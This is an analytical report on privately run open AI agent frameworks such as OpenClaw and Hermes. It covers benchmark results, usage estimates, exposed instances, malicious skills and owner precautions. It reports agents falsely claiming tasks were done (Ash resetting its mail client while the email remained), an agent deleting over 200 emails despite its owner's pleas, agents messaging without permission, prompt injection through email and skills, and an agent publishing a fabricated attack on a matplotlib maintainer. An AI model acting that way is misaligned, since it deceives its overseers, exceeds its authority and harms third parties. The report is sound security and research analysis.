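Hermes isn't tied to one company's model either. Nous Research sells subscriptions that give access to more than 300 models. The framework can run directly on the owner's computer, on another machine, or inside a container that separates it from the owner's other files, so the owner can give Hermes fairly tight limits or almost none.

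NemoClaw, from the chipmaker Nvidia, takes more of that decision away from the owner. It runs an existing agent inside a sandbox, limits it to certain folders (some of them read-only), keeps passwords and keys where the agent can't reach them directly, and filters its network traffic. Pirch and colleagues compared it with OpenClaw and two other alternatives, IronClaw and Nanobot. IronClaw was built with security as a main aim, and Nanobot's code is kept small so that people can understand it.

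| Protection | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Partial | Partial | Partial | Around the whole agent |
| Network filtering | None | Partial | None | Yes |
| System logging | None | None | None | Partial |
| Separate context for each tool | None | None | None | None |

The last row shows the limit of sandboxing. All four agents mix trusted instructions and untrusted text in the same context, so a malicious email can still influence what the model does next. The sandbox limits the damage to whatever the agent can reach, which for an email agent includes the mailbox it needs to answer mail. NemoClaw also still let new tools replace trusted ones.

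These designs support the market-constraint argument in one respect: developers built them and put them online without any procurement office asking for them on behalf of private owners. Li and colleagues classified more than 50 projects derived from OpenClaw and found that most of their changes concerned security, how the agent executes actions and where it runs. Bounded systems are therefore available to private owners, but owners may not choose them, particularly when each restriction blocks something the agent could otherwise do. Li and colleagues also compared eight agent platforms and found none that both ran on the owner's machine and was secure enough for a large company.

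### How often agents complete everyday tasks

For most of 2026, someone choosing an agent had little evidence besides demonstrations and other users' stories. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), which tests OpenClaw-style frameworks on programming, notes that earlier evaluations of coding agents mostly compared models and paid less attention to the software around them. On 24 November, Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* on a much larger test of everyday tasks, in which even the best models failed about four times in ten.

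Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) built the *ShellBench* test from more than 10 million requests that people had made to AI assistants and agreed to share. They grouped similar requests, wrote a scenario for each group and had developers turn scenarios into 100 tasks. A typical task has a request of about 43 words and a simulated computer with 188 files, including emails, receipts, spreadsheets and calendars. Some files are out of date, and some are phishing emails.

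They ran 12 models in five frameworks, including OpenClaw and Hermes. Each combination attempted each task three times at each of three levels of reasoning effort. Leaving out one model that they didn't run in Hermes, this came to 53,100 attempts. For 90 of the tasks, another AI model graded the result against a list of requirements, and an attempt passed only if it met all of them. Code tests graded the other ten. These are some of the pass rates for a single attempt:

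| Model | In OpenClaw | In Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 63.0% | 64.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.4% | 64.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 60.0% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60.0% | 61.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49.3% | 49.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 39.6% | Not tested |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 36.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 20.3% | 17.3% |

The choice of model affected scores far more than the choice of framework. Among the 11 models that ran in every framework, the model accounted for 95.7% of the variation in scores and the framework for less than 1%. Including some weak models exaggerates this difference, but among the five best models the shares were still 65.6% and 16.5%. The framework, which is the part of a private agent that is always open, therefore contributes little to the agent's reliability. Most of that reliability comes from the model, and the four best models on the list all come from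 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

The framework affects cost more than it affects pass rates. Averaged over the models, an attempt cost an estimated $0.53 in OpenClaw and $0.29 in Pi, another open framework, with nearly identical pass rates. Within OpenClaw, GPT-6 Astra cost $1.94 per attempt and GPT-6.1 Sol cost $0.33, and the cheaper model did slightly better. The fifty-turn AutoGPT run in the earlier example would have cost $10.50 and was unlikely to finish its task. In late 2026, an owner could get a task of this kind done correctly more often than not for less than a dollar.

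### How to read a 60% pass rate

The standard was strict, and some of the failures would hardly bother a private owner. In one task, the agent had to find a restaurant that every guest could reach, afford and eat at, and to name the files that supported its choice. It picked the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts, but only 152 passed, and 331 failed solely because they didn't name the required files. Those omissions might matter to a firm's auditor, because the file names let a second person check the answer.

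Other failures would matter to any user. In a task about freight bills, 40% of attempts recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment. Overall, 15.7% of attempts broke at least one safety requirement, such as keeping a private calendar entry out of a reply. The rate was 9.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 24.4% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. About one in ten attempts that got everything else right still broke a safety requirement.

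These safety figures are rougher than the pass rates. An agent can fail some requirements by leaving something out, for example if it rearranges a parent's day without mentioning who will collect the child from school. Koc and colleagues had people regrade a sample of the AI judge's decisions. These graders agreed with the judge about 90% of the time, but they upheld only 10 of the 17 safety failures in the sample. A typical task has seven or eight requirements, so a modest error rate on each can change the grade of the whole task. Nobody checked whole-task grades against human ones. The judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, was also one of the models tested.

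The paper also has an obvious conflict of interest, because its lead author works for the OpenClaw Foundation and several other authors help maintain OpenClaw. This doesn't seem to have skewed the results much in OpenClaw's favour. OpenClaw had the highest average score, but it beat Pi by only a hundredth of a percentage point, and it was the slowest of the five frameworks and on average the most expensive.

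The results of repeated attempts are more useful to an owner than the headline rate. GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of single attempts, averaged over the frameworks. It passed 75.1% of tasks at least once in three tries and 48.8% all three times. The last two figures come from the same three attempts, so they don't show accuracy dropping from 75% to 49% when the test was repeated, as Rubio-Licht describes. If each attempt had an independent 62.5% chance of success, the model would have passed about 95% of tasks at least once and only 24% every time. Its actual successes were much more concentrated in particular tasks. The agent can do about half the tasks dependably, rarely or never manages a quarter of them, and passes the remaining quarter only some of the time.

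These figures imply that another attempt at the same task succeeded about 86% of the time after one success, but only about 23% of the time after a failure. Koc (2026), in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*, cautions that some of the variation may come from the judge, which graded each attempt once. Still, an owner can learn a good deal about whether the agent can do a task by trying it once and looking closely at the result.

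It doesn't mean the owner can stop checking. Someone might have the agent prepare a morning briefing, find it correct and schedule it for every day. If the briefing is as error-prone as an average ShellBench task, about four of the next thirty will contain an error. Comparing each one with the calendar would catch the errors, but it would also use up much of the time the agent was meant to save. This is Gwern's minute of checking again, and it is hardest to justify when the last ten briefings were fine.

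ShellBench gives an agent one request at a time in a prepared workspace, so its results are weak evidence of how an agent behaves over weeks of scheduled jobs, accumulated memories and edited instructions. The nearest evidence comes from "Agents of Chaos", in which twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make six agents misbehave, so the study is a poor guide to how often things go wrong in ordinary use. But one incident shows why an agent's reports need checking. A researcher asked an agent called Ash to delete a confidential email. Ash didn't have a tool for that, and when she insisted, it reset its own email program and reported the problem solved, although the email was still on the server.

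The researchers found the same mismatch in several other cases, in which agents "reported task completion while the underlying system state contradicted those reports", as quoted in Futurism's *OpenClaw Bots Are a Security Disaster*. An owner who relied on the agent's final chat message would have learned nothing about the email. The agent may also store the false report of success in its memory and draw on it in later tasks.

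## How many people run open agents, and what do they use them for?

How much trouble these errors cause depends partly on how many agents are running. Nobody has counted them, since anyone can install OpenClaw or Hermes Agent without paying or registering. People have to estimate the number from indirect measures such as GitHub stars, downloads, model traffic and sign-ups to related services. They can also scan the internet for agents, but a scan finds only those whose owners have left them reachable from outside.

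### Stars and downloads

OpenClaw had passed 360,000 GitHub stars by May 2026, which Pirch and colleagues say made it the sixth most-starred project on the site. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 370,000 by August. As with AutoGPT, stars are better evidence of curiosity than of use, because people rarely remove a star when they lose interest, and many who install a program never star it.

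Downloads are a closer measure of use. Press accounts citing the Wall Street Journal report 22.7 million downloads of Hermes Agent since its release in February. But one owner can produce many downloads. If each update counts as a download, someone who runs Hermes on a laptop and a rented server and updates both every week will reach about 70 in eight months. If every owner did that, 22.7 million downloads would represent about 324,000 people. Developers' automated tests may also download a fresh copy each time they run, which would add downloads without adding owners.

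### Tokens

OpenRouter sells access to many companies' models through a single account and ranks the applications that send it the most tokens, among those that opt into tracking. In late November 2026, Hermes ranked first with 52.9 trillion tokens, ahead of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, with 46.6 trillion. Another OpenRouter list showed 1.75 trillion for Hermes and 488 billion for OpenClaw, while OpenRouter's page on OpenClaw showed 14 trillion. For both programs, the larger figure is about thirty times the smaller one, so the larger figures probably cover a month and the smaller ones a day.

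On 26 May the daily figures had been 629 billion tokens for Hermes and 154 billion for OpenClaw, according to the blogger Captain Jack Smith in *Hermes Agent Leads Global Token Use. What Does That Actually Mean?* Traffic from both programs therefore roughly tripled in six months. OpenClaw's stars grew by only about 3% between May and August, so anyone judging by stars might have thought interest was fading.

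Higher token use doesn't necessarily mean more owners. *Hermes Agent Challenges OpenClaw* notes that some users complain Hermes needs more tokens than OpenClaw for the same work, which could explain part of its lead. Token use also depends on an agent's settings. One owner quoted by Ma and colleagues found that their agent was waking 48 times a day to check whether anything was scheduled. Another was sending more than 100,000 tokens with each message, even a test message, and had been trying to keep the number below 20,000.

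These two owners' figures are enough to show how little the traffic reveals about the number of agents. The table gives the number it would take to produce OpenClaw's 488 billion tokens a day if they all behaved the same way:

| Assumed use of each agent | Tokens per agent per day | Number of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Five messages of 20,000 tokens | 100,000 | 4.9 million |
| 48 heartbeats of 20,000 tokens | 960,000 | 508,000 |
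| 48 heartbeats of 100,000 tokens | 4.8 million | 102,000 |

Nobody has published the average, so none of these rows is an estimate. The traffic also includes businesses and excludes owners who run a model on their own machine or buy access directly from a company such as Anthropic.

Prices can also affect the total. Nearly half of OpenClaw's tokens that month went to one model, Step 5 Preview from the Chinese company StepFun. If StepFun was giving the preview away or selling it cheaply, as companies often do, OpenClaw's traffic could drop sharply when the offer ends, even if no owner stops using OpenClaw.

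### Moltbook's 1.5 million agents

Moltbook, a social network where only AI agents were supposed to post, opened in late January 2026 and claimed 1.5 million registered agents within days. That figure would be the best available count of agents in use if it were reliable, but researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone could read and change the site's database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the database listed only about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents.

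The site didn't limit how fast a person could register agents, so a short script could have created a million of them. If one person had done that, the remaining half million would average about 29 per owner, and most owners might still have had just one. The site also couldn't check that an "agent" was an AI. A person could post under an agent's name by sending a simple web request.

Gal Nagli of Wiz concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots" (Fortune, 2026). The ratio of agents to owners doesn't quite show that, because every OpenClaw agent has a human owner, even one that decides for itself what to post. The ratio doesn't measure how much owners had to do with the posts, though it does show that 1.5 million was useless as a count of people.

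Moltbook's claimed number of accounts was also a poor count of active agents. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) collected 226,938 posts and a sample of comments from the site's first fourteen days. These came from 55,932 accounts, less than 4% of the number Moltbook claimed, though the sample may have missed some agents that only commented. The volume of comments was a poor guide to how many agents were active, since four accounts wrote about a third of the comments Li first collected, nearly all on one day.

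### Were humans posing as bots?

Li, a management scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, wanted to know how many of these accounts were acting on their own. OpenClaw agents normally visited Moltbook on a schedule called a heartbeat, at intervals of four hours or more. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post fairly regularly, and that an owner telling it to post would make its posts less regular.

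Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by their mean. Gaps of 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours have a mean of 4 hours and a standard deviation of about 0.6 hours, so their coefficient is about 0.16. Gaps of 0.1, 0.2, 12, 0.5 and 7.2 hours also average 4 hours, but their coefficient is about 1.2. Li called accounts below 0.5 autonomous and those above 1.0 human-influenced, and left those in between unclassified.

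Of the 9,838 Moltbook accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were classified as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced. The other 82% of accounts had posted too little to classify. "Human-influenced" includes accounts whose owner texts the agent a topic and lets it write the post, which is a normal way to use an agent. The 54.8% is also a share of accounts rather than posts, so it does not show that 54% of Moltbook's activity came from humans posing as bots.

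The larger problem is that irregular timing has many causes. *Autoreflection* (2026) accepts that very regular posting is good evidence of automation, but points out that an agent may post off schedule because another account mentioned it, the site made it retry, or its owner closed the laptop or ran out of tokens. An agent can also visit on time and choose not to post.

*Form Without Function* (2026) examined the 100 most active agents still posting near the end of its data. It classed the timing of 99 as irregular, yet their median gap between actions was under four minutes, and for many under one minute. People can't keep up that pace for long. Its test differed from Li's because it counted comments as well as posts and set a lower bar for irregularity, but it shows that software can produce very uneven timing without a person behind each post.

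Li had no accounts already known to be human-run or autonomous, so the main check relied on a shutdown. Moltbook went offline after the security breach and reset every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Accounts with irregular timing made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours after the restart, compared with 36.9% overall. Li took this as confirmation that humans were running them. But since every agent had to be reconnected, the early returners may have had the most attentive owners. Elsewhere in the paper, Li says that the regular agents needed no reconnecting and came back first, which contradicts the description of the test.

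Li's broader suspicion of Moltbook still seems reasonable. None of the site's famous themes, including a joke religion about crustaceans and manifestos against humanity, could be traced to an account that posted on a regular schedule. But the 54.8% figure is weak evidence of how many agents were really people.

### What owners ask for

Moltbook at least shows that people use agents for entertainment, which no employer would have asked for. Evidence on ordinary tasks comes mostly from use at work. In *RealClawBench*, Lv, Li and colleagues (2026) studied logs of 110,170 OpenClaw sessions and turned some of them into a test of 281 tasks. The agent used no tools in about 31% of the sessions, so people were often using it much like a chatbot.

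Lv and colleagues chose the test tasks to match the mix of requests in the logs, with some extra weight for rare kinds. Their published pass rates imply this breakdown:

| Type of task | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Finding information in data or code | 88 | 31% |
| Fixing code | 63 | 22% |
| Creating files | 57 | 20% |
| Building a project | 49 | 17% |
| Running commands | 24 | 9% |

Private owners may well use agents for a different mix of tasks. All the sessions came from employees of a single organisation doing their ordinary work, mostly software development. Lv and colleagues also had to drop or simplify many tasks that depended on private services, and much of a personal assistant's work with email and calendars depends on such services.

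Ma and colleagues come closer to measuring private use. They collected 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments that mentioned OpenClaw between the end of January and late April 2026, and used a language model to pick out the 73,093 in which people described their own experience. The model then sorted these by what the writer cared about and whether it had gone well. The most common concerns were what the agent could do on its own (19.9%), whether it was dependable (19.8%) and whether it was affordable (14.0%).

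The people in these posts use their agents to write software, organise notes, search the web and contact websites about guest articles. One person was getting an agent its own phone number and debit card. The study doesn't count tasks, so it can't show which of these uses are common. It also doesn't separate hobbyists from people using OpenClaw for work. A Reddit post about pitching guest articles could come from a freelancer looking for clients or a hobbyist with a blog.

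### How closely owners supervise

Judging from the figures in Ma and colleagues' paper, under 3% of the posts were mainly about supervising the agent, either by approving its actions or by stepping in, compared with 13% about what it consumed and what that cost. People may supervise carefully without writing about it, so these figures are better evidence of what bothers owners than of what they do.

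Only 29.4% of the posts about the work of watching an agent described the writer's concern as satisfied, compared with 76.1% of the posts about time. In a close reading of a sample of 240 excerpts, Ma and colleagues found that people tended to object to questions that interrupted a task. One owner wanted the agent on a Mac Mini to stop asking permission for things they had already told it to do. Another ran the agent on a machine with no screen, where the approval requests never appeared, and had to keep a browser window open to authorise each step.

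Owners were happier with limits they could set in advance. One let the agent handle outreach but had a person approve everything before it was sent. Another ran OpenClaw on a rented server so it couldn't reach their own files. A user who had helped others fix their set-ups said the ones that lasted belonged to people who could explain in a sentence what the agent did.

These examples fit part of Gwern's argument. Owners resent the minute of checking, particularly in the middle of a task. But some keep other limits without a customer or auditor demanding it, because a restricted server needs no further attention once it is running. Private owners may therefore end up with agents that have limited access but run largely unwatched. It is unknown how many do, because Ma and colleagues drew 20 excerpts at random from each of twelve categories, regardless of how many posts each category held, so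 their sample can't be used to estimate a percentage of owners. People who post on Reddit may also be more engaged with their agents than other owners.

Laboratory studies avoid that bias but have a different one. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), students used OpenClaw for five set tasks on a study computer filled with invented documents. Because the files weren't their own, the students had less reason to watch the agent closely, and the half-hour session was too short for them to get bored, as users do after ten correct briefings.

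### China

None of these measures gives a usable figure for China. Nine of the ten models that OpenClaw used most on OpenRouter in November came from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun. But owners outside China can choose these models just as easily, and owners in China who buy directly from DeepSeek don't appear in OpenRouter's figures at all. Reddit is blocked in China, so the posts Ma and colleagues studied will include few from people there.

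If many people in China run open agents, worldwide counts based on American websites could miss a large share of the world's private agents.

### Is there a defensible range?

The data don't support a range for the number of active private agents. The closest thing to a count of people is Moltbook's list of 17,000 owners, gathered in less than a week. Some may have signed up out of curiosity without running an agent, and many OpenClaw owners presumably never joined. On Reddit, Ma and colleagues' first filter found 187,479 posts by people describing their own use or attempted use. If each author wrote ten of these posts on average, about 19,000 people wrote them.

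Both figures make it plausible that at least tens of thousands of people had tried OpenClaw by April 2026, but not all of them necessarily kept it running. Of 629 Moltbook accounts that Li classed as autonomous in the first days, 474 posted nothing in the days that followed. Those agents may have been shut down, or they may have kept running without posting on Moltbook.

By late 2026 there could be millions of active private agents, but the token figures are also consistent with a small fraction of that. OpenRouter and the model providers could narrow the range by publishing how many separate paying accounts send requests from each framework. Their figures would still miss owners who run a model on their own machine.

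## What do owners risk, and does the risk make them careful?

A private owner whose agent deletes mail, leaks a password or runs up a bill bears most of the loss, so self-interest could partly replace the pressure that buyers and auditors put on a company to be careful. But it will do so only if owners expect the loss, know how to prevent it and think prevention is worth the trouble.

### An inbox in February

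Summer Yue was better placed than almost any other owner to expect trouble, because her job as director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs is to make AI systems do what people intend. According to TechBriefly (2026), her OpenClaw agent had performed well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox. When she connected her main inbox, it deleted more than 200 emails. The agent had lost her instruction to wait for approval when OpenClaw compacted its context.

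Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots of Yue pleading with the agent by instant message to stop. It carried on until she ran to the Mac mini hosting it. Fortune (2026) reports that her post about it drew nearly 10 million views. PC Gamer blamed a "rookie error" in its headline. Retellings have exaggerated the accident. Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) write in *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* that the agent deleted the entire inbox.

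"Rookie error" seems unfair, since Yue tried the agent on unimportant mail first and told it to ask before acting, which is more than many owners would do. But the test inbox was presumably too small to trigger compaction, so weeks of success couldn't reveal the fault. Her main safeguard was an instruction that worked only while it stayed in the model's context. If the agent's login had let it read and label mail but not delete it, the emails would have survived even when that instruction was lost. Yue had a motive for care and unusual expertise, and she still chose a limit that could fail without warning.

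### Stolen keys and runaway bills

An agent needs passwords and access keys for the services it uses, and Ying and colleagues note that OpenClaw often keeps them in unencrypted files. MITRE (2026), an American non-profit that tracks attacks on AI systems, reports that in January a security researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet. The researcher could use them to read the keys to connected applications and give the agents orders.

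On 22 February, someone on a criminal forum offered access to a British chief executive's computer for $25,000 in cryptocurrency. Simonovich (2026), a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, argues that the real attraction was the executive's OpenClaw assistant, which held personal conversations, company databases and the keys to a trading account. VentureBeat reports that the seller said the executive was still using it. The evidence is a criminal's advertisement, and neither Simonovich nor VentureBeat establishes that the intruder got in through OpenClaw. But the assistant had gathered in one place information that a thief would otherwise have had to search for, including company data.

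Runaway bills are usually less serious. One owner on Reddit reported waking to find that their agent had spent six hours retrying a failed task and used about 2 million tokens. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, that would cost $10. A malicious skill can make the bill larger. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) cites an experiment in which such a skill trapped agents in repeated checks and raised token use up to ninefold.

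### How many agents are exposed?

An exposed instance is an installed copy of OpenClaw whose control panel answers connections from anywhere on the internet, though a password may still keep strangers out. Li and colleagues, in their survey of agent platforms, relay reports of more than 500,000 such instances in late March, over 30,000 with material security risks and over 15,000 that attackers could directly exploit. These figures come from three separate searches, so they don't describe one population sorted by severity.

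VentureBeat printed all three figures in one table. It got the largest from an interview with Etay Maor of Cato Networks. The second comes from a scan by the security company Bitsight, which its researcher Cruz describes in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*. The third comes from another security company, SecurityScorecard, and appears with its total in HEAL Security's *15,200 OpenClaw Control Panels with Full System Access Exposed to the Internet*.

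| Figure as relayed | Origin and date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000+ facing the internet | Maor, 24 March | Results of a live search on Censys, an index of internet-connected machines; no published method |
| 30,000+ with material risks | Cruz, 27 January to 8 February | Every distinct instance seen on OpenClaw's default port over 13 days, with or without a known flaw |
| 15,000+ directly exploitable | SecurityScorecard, 9 February | Instances open to remote takeover, among 42,900 internet addresses |

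In SecurityScorecard's data, 35.4% of exposed agents were open to takeover, not the 3% you get by dividing 15,000 by 500,000. The "material risks" label in the middle row seems to be VentureBeat's, since Cruz counted exposed instances without testing each one for flaws.

The vulnerable share also changes with the definition. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports an apparently earlier count from SecurityScorecard's scan of 40,214 instances, 12,812 of them (32%) open to takeover. The same article describes 63% of deployments as vulnerable, presumably in a broader sense. Conscia, a security firm, cites the researcher Maor Dayan, who found 42,665 exposed instances and actively verified 5,194 (12%) as vulnerable. The early February scans therefore give fairly similar counts of exposed agents, in the tens of thousands, but different counts of those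 an attacker could take over.

The figure of half a million is much harder to accept. Maor said the count had been 230,000 a week earlier, and his colleague Simonovich had cited 45,000 in late February. Exposure would have had to grow elevenfold in a month. OpenClaw's GitHub stars rose by only about a third between 3 and 24 March, although Li and colleagues describe a surge of interest from China that month. The search may have counted some machines more than once or picked up pages that only mentioned OpenClaw. Nobody can check this without the search query, so the figure is best left out of any estimate.

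Exposed instances also include both private and company agents. Cruz found some in healthcare, finance and government networks, but most were in the technology sector, which includes hosting companies that rent small servers to anyone for $5. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis*, a community guide to the February scan, reports that 37% of the instances were in China, which usage figures from American websites largely miss.

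### How an agent ends up exposed

Most owners probably had to override a protection to expose an agent. According to the guide *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* (2026), the ordinary installation accepts connections only from its own machine, though a version for Docker, a tool for running software in containers, accepts them more widely by default. Cruz reports that when an owner tries to reach the agent from elsewhere, OpenClaw blocks the insecure connection and recommends a private network. The owner can turn off this check with one setting. The program then demands a password, but it accepted the single letter "a" when Cruz tried it.

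Cruz thinks owners do this because they are impatient, although he scanned servers and didn't interview anyone. He also saw online influencers recommend rented servers while warning that the agent had no guardrails. Renting a server is a sensible way to keep an agent away from one's own files, but the owner then has to reach it over the internet, which can lead to the exposure that the scans found.

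### Malicious skills and vulnerable skills

Estimates of how many skills are dangerous vary because some researchers looked for malicious skills, which are written to do harm, and others looked for security flaws, which an honest author can leave in by mistake. Li and colleagues relay the first two results below, VentureBeat relays the third, and Wang and colleagues relay the last.

| Who checked | Skills checked | What they looked for | Share found |
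|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security | 2,857 | Malicious skills | 12% |
| Bitdefender | 10,700+ | Malicious skills | 8% |
| Snyk | 3,984 | Critical security flaws | 13.4% |
| Cisco | About 31,000 | At least one vulnerability | 26% |

The first three samples came from ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace, while Cisco's covered publicly available agent skills in general. Between the first two rows, the number of malicious skills rose from 341 to at least 824, but their share fell because the marketplace had grown nearly fourfold. VentureBeat credits the 824 to Koi. A later total of 1,184 was reported without the number of skills checked, so its share can't be calculated.

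A few attackers can change these numbers a lot. Publishing on ClawHub required only a week-old GitHub account. One campaign accounted for 335 of the first 341 malicious skills, and a single attacker accounted for 354 of the later total. Many of the malicious skills showed fake error messages that persuaded users to install password-stealing software.

The scanners' results also differ. Zheng and colleagues summarise a separate study by Koc and colleagues, which used three scanners to look for dangerous skills among 67,453 submissions. Over 80% of the flagged skills were flagged by only one scanner, and just 0.69% were flagged by all three. This is partly because the scanners check for different things, such as hidden malware or risky written instructions. An owner therefore learns fairly little from one scanner's clean result.

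These shares don't measure an owner's chance of harm, because the audits counted the skills on offer, not the ones owners installed. Someone who chose ten skills at random from Koi's first audit would have had about a 72% chance of including a malicious one, but people don't choose at random. A skill that isn't malicious can also be risky. Cyera's *The OpenClaw Security Saga* counts more than 127 skills that request private keys or passwords, in some cases the master password to a password manager.

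### Warnings and fixes

OpenClaw's developers warned people about many of these risks. The installer displays security warnings, and Cruz quotes Steinberger as writing that "Most non-techies should not install this" and that the program wasn't finished. Cruz believes many users click straight through the warnings, but gives no figure.

The developers also fixed flaws quickly. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis* is sympathetic to OpenClaw and accuses SecurityScorecard of leaving out OpenClaw's protections. It lists five officially recorded flaws. The project had fixed all five by the end of January, more than a week before SecurityScorecard published its scan. The first release under the name OpenClaw also removed the option of running the gateway without authentication.

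Many owners of exposed agents hadn't installed these fixes. In SecurityScorecard's scan, 78% of the instances still used the name Clawdbot or Moltbot, so their software predated the final name change and was at least ten days old. Cruz saw the number of Moltbot instances rise after the change and couldn't explain why. At least one of the flaws also affected more careful owners. Conscia explains that an attacker could exploit it through the owner's browser, even if the agent accepted no connections from the internet.

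Some of those old copies may have been experiments that their owners forgot and left online without updates. The scans also miss every agent that its owner kept private. They show that tens of thousands of installations were poorly protected, but not what share of owners were careless. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* adds that exposure kept rising after the scan began, whereas it normally falls as people install fixes. The company attributes the rise to new users, so the rise doesn't show that existing owners ignored the news.

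Keeping up with security flaws was hard even for owners who tried. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 470 security advisories, or formal notices of a flaw, between 31 January and 15 April, an average of more than six a day. A coordinated audit produced the first 73. The number partly reflects how many researchers were looking, so a less popular agent with fewer advisories isn't necessarily safer. According to the community guide, none of the 59 outside claims tested worked against the newest code, which is reassuring only for people who run that code.

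### What owners tell each other

Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026), in *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,*, studied what people wrote about OpenClaw's security between January and July 2026. They collected more than 25,000 posts from 13 Reddit forums and had two language models look for security concerns. Both models flagged 1,218 posts. Two people read each of these, with a third settling disagreements, and kept 162 that described a concrete problem. They also kept 180 of the 358 issues labelled as security-related in OpenClaw's GitHub repository, where users and developers report faults.

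They then matched each report to a standard catalogue of software weaknesses. Because one report could describe several weaknesses, this produced 521 entries. About 35% concerned access, such as open control panels or agents with overly broad permissions. Leaks of sensitive data made up 18%, untrusted text or input that could change what the agent did made up 17%, and unsafe code, often from skills, made up 12%. One owner who had connected an agent to Discord and Telegram complained that it began sending Discord and Instagram messages without permission.

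Akhond and colleagues counted reports of flaws and didn't test whether the flaws were real. Their filter may also have missed many relevant posts. They checked 200 posts that both models had rejected and found none relevant, but with a sample of that size, up to about 1.5% of the rejected posts could still be relevant. That is around 350 posts, more than twice the number they kept. They sensibly describe their counts as lower bounds.

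The replies to the 162 posts show what some owners know. Akhond and colleagues found 543 practical suggestions in 315 comments and sorted them into seven groups:

| Suggested precaution | Share |
|---|---|
| Give the agent only the access it needs | 27% |
| Isolate it, for example in a container or virtual machine | 17% |
| Monitor it and keep records | 14% |
| Be wary of other people's skills | 12% |
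| Protect passwords and keys | 10% |
| Approve risky actions personally | 10% |
| Keep it off the open internet | 10% |

This is good advice, and much of it is what a company's security team would say. One commenter suggested giving the agent its own GitHub key that could only propose changes to code. Another said never to trust anything in the skill store. About three quarters of the suggestions are limits that an owner can largely set in advance, and the rest involve watching the agent or approving its actions. Owners in Ma and colleagues' Reddit study also preferred setting limits in advance.

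Anyone who asked could therefore get advice. But the people who gave it may not be the ones who needed it, and someone who recommends a container on Reddit may not use one. Akhond and colleagues counted suggestions but did not measure how many readers followed them.

### What owners do

There is much less evidence that owners actually take precautions. Cruz says that, judging by the community, many people bought a Mac mini specifically for OpenClaw. A separate machine protects the files on an owner's main computer, but not an email account the agent can log in to, as Yue discovered. OpenClaw's sandbox is optional, and none of the studies reports how many owners turn it on.

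The guide says that, by default, current versions ask for approval before running commands. One owner in Ma and colleagues' study was trying to stop these requests, while a commenter studied by Akhond and colleagues still confirms every change. Even owners who read each request were not fully protected. Li and colleagues list four flaws in the approval system. In one, an owner who chose "allow always" for a command could unknowingly allow a different command hidden inside it.

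The scans are the best measurements of owners' behaviour, but they detect only agents that owners have exposed. Forum posts come only from people interested enough to write. A survey of ordinary owners that recorded their settings and software versions would do far more than another scan to show how careful owners are.

Owners do seem to respond to losses they can see. Some participants in Ma and colleagues' study, for example, were trying to cut their token use. A token bill arrives soon after a mistake and shows how much it cost, but a stolen key may cause no visible loss for months, or ever. An owner can therefore run a badly protected agent for a long time and conclude that it is safe.

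Carelessness may also be a reasonable choice for the owner. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each year of causing its owner a $5,000 loss that careful set-up would prevent. The expected loss is $50 a year. If the set-up and updates take five hours a year and the owner values an hour at $20, prevention costs $100, twice what it saves. If each of the accounting firm's two hundred staff ran an agent with the same risk, the firm's expected loss would be $10,000 a year, and one security review could cover every agent, while a private owner has to do a whole review for one. The owner's $50 also excludes any losses to other people.

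If this is roughly right, more warnings will change little, because many owners already have reason to ignore them. Akhond and colleagues recommend building the precautions into the software instead. A safe default takes no effort from the owner, so it can protect people who would never have spent the five hours. It doesn't protect a copy that its owner never updates, and an owner who finds it inconvenient can switch it off.

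## What happens when a privately run agent harms someone else?

The owner of an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun took some of the precautions that Reddit users recommend. The agent ran on a virtual machine without access to the owner's files and had its own accounts, so it was unlikely to leak the owner's personal data. In February 2026, it published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular free program for drawing charts. The precautions did not help Shambaugh because they protected only the owner.

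### A rejected code change

Anyone can propose a change to matplotlib by sending a pull request, which a maintainer accepts or closes. Rathbun's request swapped one function for another to make a small piece of code about 30% faster. The programmer cekrem explains on a personal blog that the maintainers already knew about this improvement and had left it for newcomers to practise on. The task was open only to human contributors, according to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*, and Shambaugh closed the request.

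The agent, Rathbun, replied to Shambaugh with the comment "Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*) and a link to a blog post about his "gatekeeping". In about 1,100 words, Rathbun accused him of discrimination, speculated about his insecurities and invented some facts. It had also searched the web for personal information about him, which it used to argue that he was "better than this". It later published an apology but left the attack online, and kept submitting code to other projects.

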